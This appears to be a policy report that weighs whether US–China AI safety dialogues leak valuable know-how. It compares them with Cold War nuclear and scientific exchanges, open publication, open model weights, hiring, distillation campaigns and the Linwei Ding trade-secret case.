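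American scientists proposed that both countries record the vibrations from mining explosions, which would help analysts interpret signals from the network that detects secret nuclear tests. Prindle reported that the Chinese institute that had run the country's own tests declined because the data might help someone work out how powerful those tests had been. Mining explosions are not secret, but recordings of them show how the ground in a region carries vibrations, and that knowledge helps analysts learn more from old recordings of a bomb. Guest and Williams warn about the same kind of inference in AI dialogues.

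### The checks on talks and visits

Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part in the programme, described its controls in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique of that committee's report (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Officials from the State, Energy and Defense departments, the arms control agency and the White House had to approve each subject. A committee with one member from each laboratory planned the work within those limits.

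Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. They also taught American scientists how to protect sensitive information from elicitation, briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards. American delegates travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters, booked their own hotels and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve every trip. At the American laboratories, Chinese visitors stayed out of the areas where classified work took place, except for courtesy calls at the director's office.

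The planners had also listed the risks, including espionage, illegal transfers of know-how and the chance that CAEP would use the meetings to pick out experts to target. They recognised that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme or a scientist's career. All this planning was for a small programme, which at its peak paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory.

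Other foreign visitors faced much looser controls. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that Los Alamos and Sandia ran background checks on only about 5 per cent of visitors from countries the government considered sensitive. Some of the unchecked visitors had suspected links to foreign intelligence services. The auditors also found that staff might have discussed sensitive subjects with visitors without the Department of Energy's knowledge. These findings covered thousands of visitors a year, and the Chinese arms control specialists were a tiny fraction of them.

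Hecker thought the controls on the exchange programme were stifling. He had wanted to begin with basic science, because working on it together builds trust, but the US government limited the programme to arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Years later Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks, so the approved topics left out most of the people the Americans wanted to know better.

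Visitors may also have learned less than they thought. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to CAEP's main site in Mianyang and found the scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. CAEP tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, but Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

### What Peter Lee disclosed

Peter Lee was born in Taiwan and worked at Livermore and then Los Alamos, where he was an expert on measuring what happens when intense radiation hits matter. Part of his work involved the hohlraum, a small cavity that lasers heat until it fills with X-rays, which can then compress a pellet of fusion fuel. The research might one day help produce electricity, but it also lets weapons scientists study some of what happens inside a nuclear bomb without exploding one.

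In October 1997 Lee told the FBI about a trip he had made to China while employed at Los Alamos. On 9 January 1985 he met Chen Nengkuan, a CAEP scientist, in a Beijing hotel room. Chen said that he had classified questions and that Lee could answer by nodding or shaking his head, and then Chen drew a hohlraum.

Chen made no secret of what he wanted, so this was not elicitation. He made it easier for Lee to comply by letting him answer with a nod, which feels like a much smaller act than handing over a file. But the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024, and a scientist who already has a rough design may need only two or three to learn whether it is worth pursuing.

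Lee also admitted giving CAEP scientists a classified document. In *Testimony of Thomas L. Cook*, Cook (2000), a Los Alamos weapons expert who helped the FBI, told senators that Lee had done so knowingly and that the document was classified as Secret Restricted Data. It explained how to interpret temperature measurements of the radiation coming out of a hollow cavity. Cook judged that a country still testing nuclear weapons needed such methods to move from basic warheads to advanced ones. He could not say with certainty that Lee had passed on any other classified information. By the time of the case, new rules would have allowed some of Lee's work to be declassified, but not all.

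The best-documented way China got the information was by asking direct questions. Hospitality and professional pride probably helped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy*, Chinese physicists who wrote in Lee's defence described his trips in 1985 and 1997 as lecture tours. A visiting lecturer is both a guest and an authority, and may find it awkward to tell an eminent host that a question is improper. But this is a guess about Lee's state of mind, and he knew that the questions were classified.

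By 1997 Lee was working for TRW, a defence contractor, on using radar to track submarines. That May he gave a two-hour lecture in Beijing to Chinese nuclear weapons experts and revealed information about the radar, according to *Reports Show Scientist Gave U.S. Radar Secrets to China*, a 1999 New York Times article. The FBI already suspected him. Its agents followed him in China and tapped his telephones in California, the newspaper reported in *An Earlier China Spy Case Points Up Post-Cold War Ambiguities*.

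Prosecutors in Los Angeles wanted to charge Lee with espionage, but the Navy would not allow testimony about the radar in open court, and the Justice Department also had doubts. In December 1997, Lee pleaded guilty to disclosing the laser research in 1985 and to making a false statement about the 1997 trip. In March 1998, a judge sentenced him to probation, a fine and community service. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Peter Lee Case* (2001) records Senator Arlen Specter's complaint that the government made the plea deal before it finished assessing the damage from the radar lecture.

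Neither disclosure took place in the exchange programme, which did not exist in 1985 and was run by laboratories that Lee had left by 1997. But Lee and the programme's founders had both met Chen Nengkuan, one of the senior advisers who received Hecker's delegation in Beijing in October 1994. The visitors are unlikely to have known that Chen had once questioned Lee, then a Los Alamos scientist, in a hotel room, because Lee did not confess until three years later.

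The programme's travel rules would have made such a meeting harder to arrange, because delegates stayed together and answered questions when they got home. But the rules could not have stopped someone who had decided to talk. Lee's false statement about the 1997 trip also shows the limits of asking travellers to report on themselves.

### The Cox report and its critics

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That October the committee also began investigating suspected spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had brought the CIA a classified Chinese document containing details of the W-88, the most modern American submarine warhead.

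The House Select Committee published a declassified report in May 1999. In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), it concluded that China had stolen classified information on all of the most advanced American thermonuclear warheads. It said the collection effort included espionage, the study of unclassified publications and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists. Di Capua (1999) quotes the committee's argument about the exchanges at length in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. The committee accepted that official discussions were supposed to be limited to arms control and accounting for nuclear material. It objected that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside those discussions and made those Americans easier to target.

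Johnston and colleagues replied that the committee had offered almost no evidence of theft beyond the informant's document and had not asked how much China had worked out for itself. They also found plain errors, such as the committee's claim that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three types. Nuclear weapons took up only about 35 of the report's 900 pages, because the committee had turned to them in its last two months. Di Capua wrote that discussions in the exchanges had never come close to information that could benefit China's weapons programme.

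The critics were right that the committee's evidence was thin, but Di Capua did not fully answer the committee's point about the exchanges. He read it as alleging that the exchanges were a channel for secrets, but the passages he quotes mostly describe them as a way to find and approach people. Approving the agenda in advance does little to prevent that, and the programme's own planners had listed it as a risk. Several critics also had a stake in the argument. Di Capua worked on the exchanges, and Michael May, who edited the critique, had once directed Livermore.

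American intelligence agencies published the main findings of their own assessment a month before the committee's declassified report. Weapons designers from all three laboratories helped write the assessment, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), China obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which probably sped up its work on future weapons by steering it away from less promising designs. The agencies saw no sign that China had yet modernised its deployed nuclear forces as a result.

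They attributed China's technical progress to espionage, contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the media, declassified American information and China's own work. "The relative contribution of each cannot be determined," they concluded. These experts could read secret intelligence and knew the American designs in detail, but they still could not separate what China had learned by talking to scientists from what it had stolen, read or invented. People on either side of the dispute over AI dialogues have much less evidence for any claim about how much the dialogues contribute to Chinese AI.

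Hecker reports that the Jeremiah panel also advised against abandoning scientific contact and called for a separate assessment of its costs and benefits. The Cox committee had complained that nobody had made such an assessment. The committee's critics, including Panofsky in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, faulted it for not making one either.

### How the exchanges ended

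The exchanges had begun to collapse by the time the panel gave its advice. In February 1999, a month after the committee completed its classified report, Chinese agencies began postponing joint work and visits. A senior Chinese arms control official cancelled a trip to Sandia because being seen at an American weapons laboratory would inflame passions further.

In March the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and another scientist at the laboratory, Wen Ho Lee, came under suspicion. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he was held in solitary confinement over files he had copied and eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him, although Hecker considers Wen Ho Lee's security violations serious. In this atmosphere Congress and federal agencies strongly discouraged any contact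 with Chinese laboratories.

Hecker tried to restart the exchanges in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from the American government stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The general had personal reasons to insist, because many Chinese people had believed the committee's accusations. Scientists honoured for building China's bomb found that even their friends and relatives thought they had copied it.

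After moving to Stanford University, Hecker met many of the same Chinese scientists unofficially. From 2014 they held workshops in Beijing on nuclear terrorism and on tracing the origin of nuclear material. China had severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese participants after 2013, more than a decade before it put similar limits on AI engineers. The unofficial workshops came closer to what Hecker had originally wanted than the official programme had, and both sides reported what they learned to their governments.

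### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference is that nuclear scientists had rules about what was secret. Those who worked on weapons held security clearances, their secret documents were marked, and they could go to prison for a breach. Lee could not claim that he had misjudged what he was allowed to share. Most AI secrets belong to companies, which make their own rules. A panel of government officials would struggle to approve a safe agenda for an AI dialogue, because most of them would not know what the companies wanted to keep secret.

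A leaked idea is also easier to use in AI than in nuclear weapons. Panofsky argued that China would find it very hard to build a new kind of warhead from stolen information without testing it, and China had signed the test ban treaty. An AI developer who hears a good idea for training a model can test it on a small scale within days, without anyone noticing.

The exchanges resemble AI dialogues more closely in what visitors wanted to learn. Hecker believes that Chinese scientists cared less about particular weapons facts than about how American laboratories worked, because research methods stay useful after particular facts go out of date. They wanted to see how the laboratories drew on universities, recruited young scientists and used experiments to check computer models. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Much of what it learned was never classified,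 and the Americans had explained some of it willingly.

A Chinese visitor could learn similar things from an AI company's safety team, such as who can delay a model's release or how the company decides that a test has failed. An employee would probably be happy to explain this, and one purpose of a safety dialogue is to spread such practices. But the same knowledge could help a rival run a better laboratory.

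## Dialogues compared with open publication, distillation and theft

During the Cold War, the United States made its first attempt to measure what a rival, the Soviet Union, gained from scientific contact. The evidence from that period suggests that the Soviet Union gained far less from meetings between scientists than from spying, smuggling and legal purchases. The same is probably true of AI, where a Chinese company can read American papers, hire American-trained staff and query American models millions of times. The main exception would be an unpublished idea short enough to explain in conversation.

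### What the Corson panel found in 1982

In the early 1980s some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared that Soviet weapons designers were benefiting from American research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academy of Sciences, 1982), the panel concluded that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

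In *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*, Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) endorsed a senior official's estimate that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70 per cent of the militarily useful technology acquired from the West. Other Soviet organisations got most of the rest by buying it legally or reading publications. Direct exchanges between scientists and students accounted for "a very small percentage". Six panel members with the highest security clearances met intelligence officials twice that year to examine the secret evidence, including Wolfgang Panofsky, who later criticised the Cox committee's report on China.

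That estimate was one official's judgement rather than a count. The six members acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had focused on the bigger channels and had not looked specifically at open communication. They compared finding a loss through universities to finding a needle in a haystack, because even a known loss was hard to trace to a particular Soviet weapon.

The losses may also have been small because the government was already screening visitors. An interagency committee checked the plans of visitors from communist countries and gave about 7 per cent of them a formal review. It judged that roughly a third of those reviewed, or a little over 2 per cent of all the visitors, posed a significant problem. The government usually asked for a change to the programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead. Nobody does this kind of screening for a Track II dialogue on AI. Intelligence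 officials also warned the panel that private exchanges would be much harder to monitor than official ones.

The United States also learned from the exchanges, as American participants had reported a significant amount about Soviet military technology. Deutch and colleagues found that information flowed more evenly between senior scientists than between junior ones, which is mildly reassuring about dialogues, where most participants are senior.

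### Conferences in the Pentagon's 1985 paper

Three years later the Pentagon published figures from the Soviet side. A KGB officer code-named Farewell had given Western governments internal documents about collecting foreign technology. The documents described a commission that ran Soviet weapons production and sent spies and trade officials long lists of what its engineers needed, with each item called a "requirement".

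According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the commission had identified at least 35 scientific conferences as possible sources. Soviet military intelligence came back from an international radar conference with improved circuit designs for satellite radars, and the KGB used a meeting on integrated optics to find ways of making better fibre-optic equipment. The Soviets judged some of this material among the most significant they had obtained for military projects.

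Soviet officials estimated that the conferences had saved them about 100 person-years of research. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, part of a 1987 study of export controls, reported that Western technology had saved just two Soviet ministries more than 100,000 person-years between 1976 and 1980. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period or organisations, but they suggest that conferences supplied roughly a thousandth of the benefit. Both figures come from Soviet officials who, as the 1987 panel noted, had reason to exaggerate their success.

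The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two other organisations that mostly collected openly helped meet about 20 per cent of the requirements that the Soviets had fully satisfied, but accounted for only about 5 per cent of the acquisitions they considered most significant. These figures are divided by which organisations collected the material, not by how they collected it, so they do not show how much of the best material came from scientific contact. The Soviet officers at the radar conference worked for military intelligence, so whatever they learned there would have counted towards the intelligence services' total. The same problem affects the 70 per cent estimate that the Corson panel heard, because intelligence services also collected openly.

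American experts disagreed about how much all this had helped the Soviet Union. The Pentagon said that illegally acquired equipment had helped cut the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. The 1987 panel thought the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and did not appear to be catching up. Its members argued that copying an advanced device often depends less on having the device than on having factories and engineers that can make it.

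The biggest difference between the Soviet case and AI today is that Chinese AI companies could put a good idea to use quickly, since they have excellent engineers and large, though restricted, supplies of computing power. The Soviet record is reasonable evidence that scientists tend to give away little at meetings, but it doesn't show what a Chinese company could do with the information they do share.

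### The panel's four tests and NSDD-189

The Corson panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, and little time passed between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
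- The United States was the only source of information about it, or any other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The panel wanted the government to consider classifying research that would soon lead to military products. For research in a small "gray area", it would have let the government keep certain foreign nationals off a project, or see a manuscript 60 days before publication and ask for changes. Its members worried more about the know-how a visitor picks up by working on a project for months than about talk.

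The Reagan administration adopted much of this thinking in September 1985 in directive NSDD-189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), cites the Corson study and defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It says the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the directive says the government should classify it, ideally before awarding the grant. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued that its wording and a covering memorandum left officials a loophole.

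A published paper on AI safety would fail the panel's fourth test, because researchers in many countries, including China, work on the same problems. An American company's secret method of training models could pass all four. NSDD-189 doesn't protect discussion of that method, since the directive explicitly separates fundamental research from proprietary research. The Cold War consensus therefore supports letting a professor talk freely at a dialogue, but gives little support for letting a company engineer do the same.

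### Papers, open models and hiring

Published papers remain the easiest way for AI knowledge to cross borders. A good paper gives the equations, the settings and often the code, so a reader in Beijing learns more from it than from talking to its author for an hour. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner in AI safety. Even so, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

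Stanford University's AI Index counted about 10,000 joint US–China AI papers in 2021, roughly four times as many as in 2010, though growth had almost stopped by 2021. The magazine Wired found that 141 of 5,290 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference had authors from institutions in both countries. That is under 3 per cent, but each paper probably involved months of shared work, the kind of contact that worried the Corson panel most.

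Some developers also publish their model weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer's permission and train it further. Chinese companies now do this more than American ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found in 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads of open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. American worries about what China learns from a dialogue should therefore take into account that China's best-known AI companies give away entire models, which American companies use.

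Open weights contain the result of training but not the data or the failed attempts, and a developer may release an older or weaker model while keeping the best one. But DeepSeek and some of its rivals have also published detailed technical reports, which fill many of these gaps.

Hiring can transfer knowledge that papers and model weights don't contain. In early 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, to lead its AI research. That December its rival Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, chief AI scientist. Their new colleagues can question them every day for years, while a dialogue participant has two days and may never talk to anyone with the relevant knowledge.

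There are no good figures for how much American AI knowledge reaches China in this way. Hiring from America is valuable to Chinese companies, but they don't seem to depend on it, since most of DeepSeek's staff were trained in China.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model many questions, such as programming problems, and collects the answers. It removes the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude.

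A company that distils a stronger model copies its behaviour without seeing its weights or learning how its developer trained it. This saves time and money, but is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and a grey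 market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one path, software switched to another.

These quantities are far larger than conversation could produce. A billion tokens is about 750 million English words. Someone who spoke nonstop for 16 hours over a two-day meeting, at 150 words a minute, would say 144,000 words. Producing a billion tokens would take more than 5,000 such meetings. A speaker at a dialogue is also much less likely than a chatbot to answer the same kind of question ten thousand times.

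Anthropic had published more specific figures in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It traced about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The agencies went further, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They published long lists of the models involved but little that would let an outsider check how much each Chinese model had gained. They wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of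 DeepSeek's models, but the dates as published can't be right. The list for Moonshot includes a small model whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American firms also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

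The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegation about false accounts and evasion of regional bans. It is harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Even if it is only one factor, distillation has moved far more useful material than anyone has attributed to a dialogue.

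### The Linwei Ding case

Court records give the clearest account of how an insider can take AI secrets. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files for almost a year from 21 May 2022. He allegedly pasted their contents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's system for detecting data transfers.

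More than 1,000 files left Google this way. They covered the design of its own AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and custom networking hardware. Nobody could pass on most of this material in conversation. A dialogue participant might remember a system's general layout but could not recite a chip's instruction set.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up wrote to Ding about a job as chief technology officer, with a salary of about $14,800 a month plus stock. Ding later spent five months in China and met investors on the start-up's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A document he circulated to its members said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

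Google had guards, access badges, activity logs and automated checks for physically impossible travel. Ding got around one of these safeguards by asking a colleague to scan his badge at the office while he was in China. Google noticed some new uploads in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Late that month, the company learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Only then did it discover the earlier copying, more than nineteen months after the first upload.

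A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

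Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. Many Chinese founders appeal to national policy in this way when they want money. The ruling is a reason not to assume that everyone who takes technology to China does so for the state.

It is also unclear whether anyone in China benefited. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. This was a defence argument, but the public evidence of what he took is much stronger than the evidence of what he did with it. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Chinese investor that backed Zhisuan, according to VOA's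 *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### The routes side by side

The table compares these routes with a two-day dialogue of about forty people. "Usefulness" means usefulness to a foreign company trying to build advanced AI.

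| Route | Volume | Secrecy | Usefulness | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Thousands of joint US–China papers a year, and many more by one side alone | None | High: full methods and often code | Little, and both countries benefit |
| Open model weights | Entire models, some with a trillion learned numbers | None after release | Very high: ready to run and adapt | Hard to separate from the benefits; many of the best open models are Chinese |
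| Hiring | Few senior people, each with years of experience | Mixed: general skill and remembered secrets | Very high: a new employee can answer questions | Mostly anecdotal, and most moves are legal |
| Distillation | Billions of tokens, according to NSA, CISA and FBI | Low to moderate: answers from products on sale, sometimes with reasoning the developer meant to hide | High for catching up, lower for overtaking | Detailed accusations, which China rejects |
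| Insider theft | More than 1,000 files in the Ding case | High | High for a company with the engineers and machines to use them | Proven theft, but no public proof that a rival benefited |
| Two-day dialogue | About 16 hours of talk | Usually low, but high if an insider reveals something | Usually low, occasionally high | No public case of a leaked technical secret |

Compared with open publication, distillation and theft, dialogues transfer the least information and have the least evidence of harm. But the ranking for usefulness is an average, and a secret's value depends little on its length.

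### What two days of talk could carry

Model weights are far too large to pass on in conversation. A model with a trillion learned numbers takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second, whatever the language. At that rate, reading out the weights would take roughly 6,500 years. Sixteen hours of speech carries about 280 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph.

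An idea for training a model can be far smaller. The core of the method that DeepSeek published for R1 fits in a few sentences. A developer gives a capable language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the developer adjusts it to make the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Over many thousands of repetitions, the model learns to reason at length and to check its own work.

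A listener would still have to choose the problems, write the software and find settings that keep the training stable. But an expert who heard those sentences before anyone had published them would have known what to work on for the next three months. A negative result can take even fewer words to convey. DeepSeek reported that it had tried two other popular approaches, one of which scored each step of the model's reasoning, and had not got them to work well. Before that was published, an expert who overheard "we gave up on scoring the steps" at dinner would have learned something valuable.

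Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for worrying about such secrets in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as bigger computers do. He wrote that leading companies had stopped publishing their ideas and were now working on the breakthroughs that would overcome the limited supply of training text. He thought a rival that obtained those breakthroughs could gain as much as it would from a computing cluster ten or more times as large. He also wrote that thousands of people at the companies had access to important secrets, with few background checks or internal barriers, and that some talked about work at parties in San Francisco.

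He was writing about company security in general, but the argument applies to dialogues too. An idea that makes each chip do more is worth most to a country short of chips, as China is under American export controls. Such an idea can be passed on without smuggling anything or leaving a record, and it can't be taken back. The absence of known leaks isn't very reassuring either, since a single successful leak could outweigh a hundred harmless meetings.

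The value of a leak depends on how soon the rival would have had the same idea anyway. Suppose a Chinese company spends $100 million a month on computing for training, and an American idea would triple the training it gets for each dollar. Learning the idea is equivalent to an extra $200 million of computing a month until the company would have found it independently. The leak is worth about $100 million if that would have taken two weeks, $800 million if four months, and $3.6 billion if eighteen months. These numbers are invented, but they show why Aschenbrenner and people who are relaxed about leaks can agree that a secret is short and powerful and still disagree about the danger.

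The dialogue's share of the risk depends on how many people know the secret. If a thousand employees know it and each works 250 days a year, there are 250,000 person-days a year on which one of them might let it slip. Two of them attending a two-day dialogue add four. Each person-day at the dialogue would have to be more than 60,000 times as risky as an ordinary one for the dialogue to add as much risk as a year of everyone's ordinary work. If only ten people know the secret and two of them attend, the figure falls to about 600. That is still a large multiple, but it is far easier to imagine a dialogue being that risky if a trained questioner is in the room. A company that sends staff to a dialogue would do better to choose people who don't know its most closely held ideas than to worry about those who know only what is common knowledge in the industry.

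### How quickly rivals reproduce a secret

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how long a method stays secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors copying it. The company published the general result that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more time to think, but it did not publish the detailed method.

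DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and Alibaba released one the following week. In January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and an account of the method. R1 performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which had been among the industry's most valuable secrets.

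American agencies accuse DeepSeek of extracting reasoning abilities from American models, so it may have had help. But it had published an important part of its training method in February 2024, well before o1 came out. Within days of R1's publication, a small team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect on a simple number game for about $30 of computing, so the method works without stolen answers to copy. OpenAI's announcement had probably given rivals the most useful information, that the approach was worth a large investment.

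This case counts against the most alarming version of Aschenbrenner's argument. A participant who leaked the recipe at a dialogue in October 2024 would have saved a Chinese company a few months at most, and perhaps only weeks. A leak a year earlier would have been much more serious, because few outsiders then suspected that the approach would work so well. Leaks are most dangerous before a company has released anything that shows what is possible.

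Some leads last longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Chinese models were still some months behind late in 2026.

The evidence better supports the view that ordinary dialogues do little to narrow this gap. If papers, open models, hiring, distillation and theft together have left China seven months behind, one more channel that carries 16 hours of mostly general talk is unlikely to change much. Chips may also be the main constraint, in which case ideas alone won't close the gap. But losing two months of a seven-month lead would matter to an American company, and a good idea about using chips efficiently would help Chinese companies ease that constraint. This is a good reason to keep the people who run a company's most advanced training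 out of the dialogues.

### What publication no longer reveals

The common argument that the risk is trivial because AI research is open anyway has become less convincing since 2017, when Google researchers published the design on which nearly all large language models still depend. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on commercially important generative AI for six months and had made publication harder in general.

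The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to what companies still keep secret. Companies presumably withhold the ideas they think a competitor could use, so their remaining secrets are likely to be more valuable on average than what they publish.

A rival can't get these ideas through distillation either. Questioning a finished model reveals how it behaves, but not which experiments its developer abandoned or what the next model will do differently. A rival needs documents or people to learn those things. Theft and hiring provide more of both than a dialogue does, but a dialogue can let someone who could never get into the company's offices meet a well-informed employee.

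## Government research-security guidance applied to a dialogue

Since about 2019, several governments have issued rules and advice on research security, which means protecting research from theft, covert influence and misuse by foreign states. Much of the advice would suit an unofficial AI dialogue, but most of the binding rules are conditions of public research grants, so they cover university scientists but few people at think tanks and private AI companies.

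In a hypothetical case, a European non-profit invites three Americans to a two-day meeting on AI safety in Kuala Lumpur in March 2027 and offers to pay for their flights and hotels. The Americans are a computer science professor with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a think-tank fellow who used to work at the State Department, and an engineer who tests unreleased models at a frontier AI company. The Chinese guests include a professor from Tsinghua, a scientist from a university that does military research, an engineer from an AI company, and a researcher from CICIR, an institute of the MSS.

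### Whom the rules cover

In January 2021 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), ordering federal agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign governments. Scientists who apply for federal grants now list their foreign posts and funding on standard forms, and large research institutions must run security programmes. In *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions*, Prabhakar (2024), then President Biden's science adviser, said these programmes must cover cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training, and export control training for those who need it.

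The requirement applies to universities, federally funded research centres and non-profit research institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The professor's university probably passes that threshold. The fellow's think tank almost certainly doesn't, though an organisation like RAND, which runs research centres for the government, could. The engineer's company isn't covered because it operates for profit. Prabhakar encouraged agencies to ask the same of other bodies that receive that much federal research money, but did not require them to.

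Even the professor faces few rules on travel. Staff who travel abroad for work must take a training course once every six years. The university must record their trips only if a funding agency decides that a particular grant is risky enough. In September 2025 COGR, an association of American research universities, listed the government's travel training as still pending. In February 2026 the Association of American Universities was waiting for the final travel guidelines, according to its *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*. More general training is available, and NSF has required it of senior staff on its grant proposals since December 2025. The professor has therefore probably taken an online course on foreign interference, but may have had no federal training on how to behave in Kuala Lumpur.

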